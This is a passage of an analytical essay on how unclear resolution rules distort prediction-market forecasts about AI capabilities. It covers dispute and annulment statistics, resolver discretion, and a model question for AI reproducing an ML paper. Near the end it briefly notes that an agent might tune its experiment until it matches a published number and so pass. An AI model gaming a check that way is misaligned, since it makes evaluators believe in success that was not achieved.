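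Nobody is likely to spend another $10 million to repeat the Navier–Stokes proof, so a resolver has little evidence beyond the original prompts and logs. OpenAI offered its prompts to Buckmaster and Alpöge, who know enough to recognize a hint but were competing with OpenAI over the same problem. A mathematician with no stake in the dispute would be a better person to read them.

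## How unclear rules affect forecasts, and how to write clearer ones

Forecasters have to choose a number long before a resolver sees any logs. On a vague question, they have to estimate both what AI will do and what the resolver will accept. The two estimates combine like this:

P(YES) = Σ P(the event happens in way *i*) × P(the resolver counts way *i*)

The forecast adds up the ways the event could happen, without overlap, multiplying the chance of each by the chance that the resolver counts it. Suppose a forecaster thinks an agent has a 30% chance of finishing a task without help, a 40% chance of finishing with help that people will argue about, and a 30% chance of failing. The forecaster expects the resolver to count a clear success 95% of the time, allowing for lost records or an odd ruling, a disputed success half the time, and a failure never. The forecast is then 0.30 × 0.95 + 0.40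 × 0.5, or 48.5%. If the resolver seems stricter and would count only 20% of disputed successes, the forecast drops to 36.5%, even though the forecaster's view of the agent's abilities hasn't changed.

Someone who sees only the 48.5% can't infer the forecaster's view of AI from it. A second forecaster could also arrive at 48.5% by giving a clean success only a 10% chance and a disputed one 78%. The second forecaster puts the chance that the agent will finish the task at 88%, compared with the first's 70%, but considers a clean success only a third as likely as the first does.

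Annulment returns all bets, so a market price should reflect only the cases in which the question gets an answer. If the first forecaster expected the resolver to annul every disputed success, the right price would be 0.285 ÷ 0.60, or 47.5%. This is almost the same as the previous price, even though the resolver behaves quite differently.

### Prices that include the resolver

In May 2026, a trader separated the two estimates on Manifold's *Will a multi-agent AI system publicly outperform a solo frontier model*, whose headline also specifies a "live benchmark" and a July 2026 deadline. The trader, an account marked as a bot, had found a Microsoft system of more than 100 agents that scored 88.45% on a security benchmark, compared with 83.1% for the best single model. It put the chance of YES at 95%, while the market price was 82%. It attributed this 13-point gap to the resolver's discretion,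 because the resolver could read "publicly outperform" and "live benchmark" more narrowly than the criteria did, and it made a smaller bet partly for that reason.

If the account was right, other traders saw about an 86% chance that the resolver would count the result (0.82 ÷ 0.95). But only 189 mana had been traded, so perhaps nobody had bothered to correct the price.

Manifold's *AI for AI 1* (2024) asked when an AI would be able to do the machine-learning work of an intern, and its creator warned that the resolution would be somewhat subjective. In May 2026, traders still put only a 75% chance on "by January 1, 2026", a date more than four months past. What AI could do by that date could no longer change, so most of the remaining doubt was probably about how the creator would judge it.

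Traders can ask a question's creator to rule on a hypothetical case, but they don't always want to. In the comments on *Ambiguity in prediction market resolution is harmful*, one trader described betting on a guess about how the resolver would rule, then asking publicly, then betting again on the answer. Another pointed out that asking informs everyone, so guessing correctly and keeping quiet is more profitable. Vague rules therefore reward traders for studying the resolver instead of AI.

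### How often questions go wrong

The best figures on disputes come from Polymarket, which settles most questions through a system called UMA. Someone proposes an answer, and it stands unless another person puts up money to challenge it. If that happens, holders of UMA's cryptocurrency vote. *What Prediction-Market Contracts Reveal at Launch* (Mahrous and Di Pietro, 2026) reports challenges in 1,634 of 529,408 markets, or 0.31%. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) reports 558 challenges among 140,582 listed events. *Unlocking the Forecasting Economy* (2026) counts 2,358 disputed markets, and *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) gives a higher dispute rate for proposals to UMA.

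Metaculus annuls some questions, though it has no comparable challenge system. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) puts Metaculus's historical annulment rate at about 8%. The researchers also had AI agents write 1,499 questions, mostly about current affairs, and hired an expert to resolve 100 of them by hand. Three needed annulling. From that, they estimated a rate of 3.9%, with a plausible range of 1.1% to 8.4%.

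| What the source counts | Rate |
|---|---|
| Polymarket markets challenged (Mahrous and Di Pietro) | 0.31% |
| Polymarket events challenged (Wen and colleagues) | 0.40% |
| Markets settled through UMA and challenged (*Unlocking the Forecasting Economy*) | Under 1% |
| Proposals to UMA challenged (*Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems*) | About 1.5% |
| Metaculus questions annulled (Bosse and colleagues) | About 8% |
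| AI-written questions that need annulling (Bosse and colleagues) | 3.9% |

None of these rates is specific to questions about AI agents. More than 40% of Mahrous and Di Pietro's full sample consists of bets on whether a cryptocurrency will rise or fall within 15 minutes, which rarely leave much to interpret. All three faulty questions that Bosse and colleagues found failed because a data source was unavailable, not because of an ambiguous word like "autonomously".

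Disputes are also more common in larger markets, since people have little reason to pay to challenge a tiny one. The challenged markets made up 0.31% of those Mahrous and Di Pietro could check but 8.6% of the trading, so the average challenged market was about 28 times as large as the average market.

In the comments on the LessWrong post *Ambiguity in prediction market resolution is still harmful*, people disagreed about whether even a 5% chance of a strange ruling would be tolerable. One participant thought it would be, since traders could allow for it in their prices. The post's author replied with an imaginary security that has a 95% chance of following Google's share price and a 5% chance of following the number of hairs on its chief executive's head. The first participant still saw no great problem, because someone who bets on 10,000 markets might get 500 strange rulings but would win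 about as many of them as they lost.

That works for a trader with thousands of small bets, provided the odd rulings are random, but it doesn't help someone who wants to learn about AI from a single price. Another commenter pointed out that if the imaginary security fell 10%, nobody would know whether Google was in trouble or its chief executive was going bald. The author also expected ambiguity to be most common in controversial cases, where people most need a source they can trust.

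A participant in the same discussion agreed that under 5% of Polymarket's questions were contentious but thought AI questions were much worse. This participant guessed that 33% of AI questions on Metaculus and 66% of those on Manifold were ambiguous enough to change their own forecast by more than 10%. The ambiguities they had in mind, such as whether a benchmark score may come from a majority vote over several attempts, are very common in AI questions.

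A low dispute rate can also hide a serious problem, because traders seldom dispute a question when nobody claims the event has happened. Suppose companies claim success on 10 of 100 AI questions, and traders dispute five of those claims. The dispute rate is 5% across all 100 questions but 50% among the 10 where a company claimed success.

### An annulled question about AI forecasters

Metaculus question 7024, on when an AI program will be better than humans at making Metaculus forecasts, opened in April 2021. In March 2025, its median forecast was 2031. By June 2026, Metaculus had annulled the question, so none of its 185 forecasters received a score.

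Metaculus doesn't give a reason alongside the result, but its general policy narrows the possibilities a little. Metaculus resolves a question as "ambiguous" when the facts are unclear and annuls it when the facts are clear but the question isn't. It may annul a question because the criteria omitted something, events overturned an assumption, or the question had no clear way to resolve NO.

Similar questions have had many gaps in their rules. On Manifold's *By which years will AI be shown to have a better log*, a market comparing AI forecasts with those of Metaculus users, Eli Lifland had to ask whether the AI could see the community's forecast. The creator was unsure at first but later ruled that it couldn't. Another trader noted that human forecasters would start using AI tools themselves, which would change the standard for "better than humans" over time. The result also depends on which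 humans the AI is compared with. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) reports that Metaculus' top forecasters still beat individual bots as of May 2026, but a bot could lose to them and still beat an ordinary user. Any of these problems could justify an annulment, though none is known to be the reason for this one.

Annulling a question that has gone wrong is often the fairest choice, but Manifold's *How bad is it to resolve a market as N/A?* objects that it throws away people's work. A written fallback can avoid this. Jacob Pfau's fallback on Manifold was to use his own probability if nobody ran the test. This was subjective, but traders knew about it in advance.

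### The letter or the spirit

A resolver can follow the exact words of the criteria or the evident purpose of the question. Either approach can cause problems, as markets on Venezuela's 2024 presidential election showed. The government declared Nicolás Maduro the winner, while the opposition published more credible figures showing that its candidate, Edmundo González, had won. According to *Ambiguity in prediction market resolution is still harmful*, Manifold's rule was to resolve to whoever the electoral council declared the winner, which clearly meant Maduro. Polymarket's rules made official Venezuelan information the primary source but also mentioned credible reporting. Its market resolved to González after traders had bet $6.15 million.

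Manifold's rule was easy to predict, but its answer probably misstated who won the vote. Polymarket's answer was probably correct, but anyone who had relied on the words "primary resolution source" lost money.

Adding detail to a question's rules doesn't necessarily bring them closer to its intent, because each extra condition is another way for the event in the headline to happen without meeting the criteria. A Kalshi market on student debt carefully defined "broad-based" relief but also required a law or an executive order. The government then announced the relief by another route, and traders who had predicted it lost, according to a comment on *Ambiguity in prediction market resolution is harmful*. *Mantic Monday*, a column about prediction markets, reports that traders have coined the word "rulescuck" for someone who loses an otherwise correct bet on a technicality.

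Naming a source can cause problems if the source is wrong. *Mantic Monday* also describes a market on whether Russia would capture a Ukrainian town, which was to be resolved using a research institute's maps. A few hours before the market resolved, the maps wrongly showed the town as captured. Polymarket paid out on YES, and the institute later said the change was unapproved. Leaving the source out is no better. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (2026) excluded a Kalshi market on the month's top AI model from its experiment because the rules didn't name a ranking and plausible rankings can disagree.

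In questions about unassisted work, strict wording is better for anything that can be checked in a log, such as whether anyone sent a message during a run. Deciding whether a prompt gave away the main idea of a proof takes judgment, so the criteria should specify who makes that decision.

Another solution is to ask separately whether any system will finish the task with any amount of help and whether one will do so under strict rules. In the example at the start of this section, the two forecasts would be about 70% and 30%, which are more informative than a single 48.5%.

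### Better drafting

Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* recommend a test from the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, in which a clairvoyant who can see the whole future should be able to say definitively whether a question's criteria have been met. "Will an AI exhibit a goal not supplied by its human creators?" fails because the clairvoyant would first have to know what counts as a goal. A question that uses "autonomously" without defining it fails for the same reason.

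The evidence on wording is mixed. Mahrous and Di Pietro compared disputed markets with undisputed ones on the same topic, from the same quarter and with the same type of source. Each additional school grade of reading difficulty was associated with 23% higher odds of a dispute. Markets with any clause about edge cases had 3.8 times the odds of those with none, probably because writers add these clauses when they expect trouble. Among markets with such clauses, fuller coverage was associated with lower odds. These results don't prove that simpler rules prevent disputes, since complicated subjects may need complicated rules.

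Wen and colleagues showed language models the rules for 1,098 events, half of them disputed, and the best model classified only 57% correctly as disputed or undisputed. They concluded that clear wording isn't decisive, but the result mainly shows that models couldn't spot the faults from 12 examples, not that the faults don't matter. According to both studies, nobody can reliably predict which individual events will be disputed.

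Models may be more useful for drafting. *Mantic Monday* suggests having them write pages of edge cases, since they don't get bored. A writer would still have to cut most of the list, or the rules would become too hard to read.

### A model question

In the intern market on Manifold, an AI was expected to turn a paper into rough working code, but the market's creator decided what met that standard. The draft question below uses a similar task but specifies what interventions, preparation and hints are allowed, what the budget is, and who resolves it.

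> **Will an AI agent reproduce a new machine-learning paper without human help in March 2027?** On March 1, three judges named here will draw a paper at random from those posted in February that have no public code and would cost under $1,000 to rerun. They will publish one numerical result to match and the allowed error. Each developer may enter one system, and must give the judges a frozen, working copy of its model, prompts and software before the draw. The judges will give every system the paper and the same one-paragraph instruction, which will describe the task and limits but not how to do the work. Systems may use the web, except for code from the paper's authors. During a run, nobody may message the system, approve its steps or change anything, but the judges may restart a crashed machine from its last saved state. Each system gets one run of up to 72 hours, $5,000 of computing at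 list prices and one submission, and may run copies of itself within those limits. The judges will rerun the code and publish all logs, and may not bet. This resolves YES if at least two judges find that a system matched the result and followed the rules, N/A if nobody enters, and NO otherwise.

Most of the earlier disputes would have a clear answer under these rules.

| Earlier dispute | Under the draft | Rule that decides it |
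|---|---|---|
| Approvals in the Vanguard run | Not allowed | Nobody may approve steps |
| Boulder strategist added mid-run | Not allowed | Nobody may change anything |
| Gemini's map in the second run | Allowed | Part of the frozen software |
| "Use induction" | Not allowed | Judges write the only instruction |
| Redirecting agents on Navier–Stokes | Not allowed | Nobody may message the system |
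| AlphaProof's three days | Allowed, just | 72 hours |
| o1-ioi's 10,000 submissions | Not allowed | One submission |
| OpenAI's choice of olympiad graders | Doesn't arise | Judges named in advance |
| Polymarket's olympiad sources | Doesn't arise | Judges have agreed to rule |

Suppose these rules exclude 35 of the 40 percentage points of disputed success in the first example and leave five in dispute. The forecast becomes 0.30 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.5, or 31%. The resolver's leniency can now change the forecast by at most five points instead of 40.

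The remaining arguments would probably be about the paper. Some papers describe every setting and others leave out many, so a randomly chosen paper could make the task very easy or impossible. The published number might also be wrong, in which case an agent that got the true result would fail, while one that adjusted its experiment until it matched the paper might pass.

The draft allows software built specifically for reproducing papers, as long as its developer finished it before the draw. Someone who regards that as disguised human work won't be satisfied with a YES. A YES also wouldn't show that the winning system is reliable, because one of many entrants could succeed by luck.

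The frozen copy is the hardest condition to enforce. AI companies are unlikely to hand over their best models or let anyone publish full logs, so many might not enter. If only a few weak systems entered and failed, the question would resolve NO even if a much better agent could have done the work.
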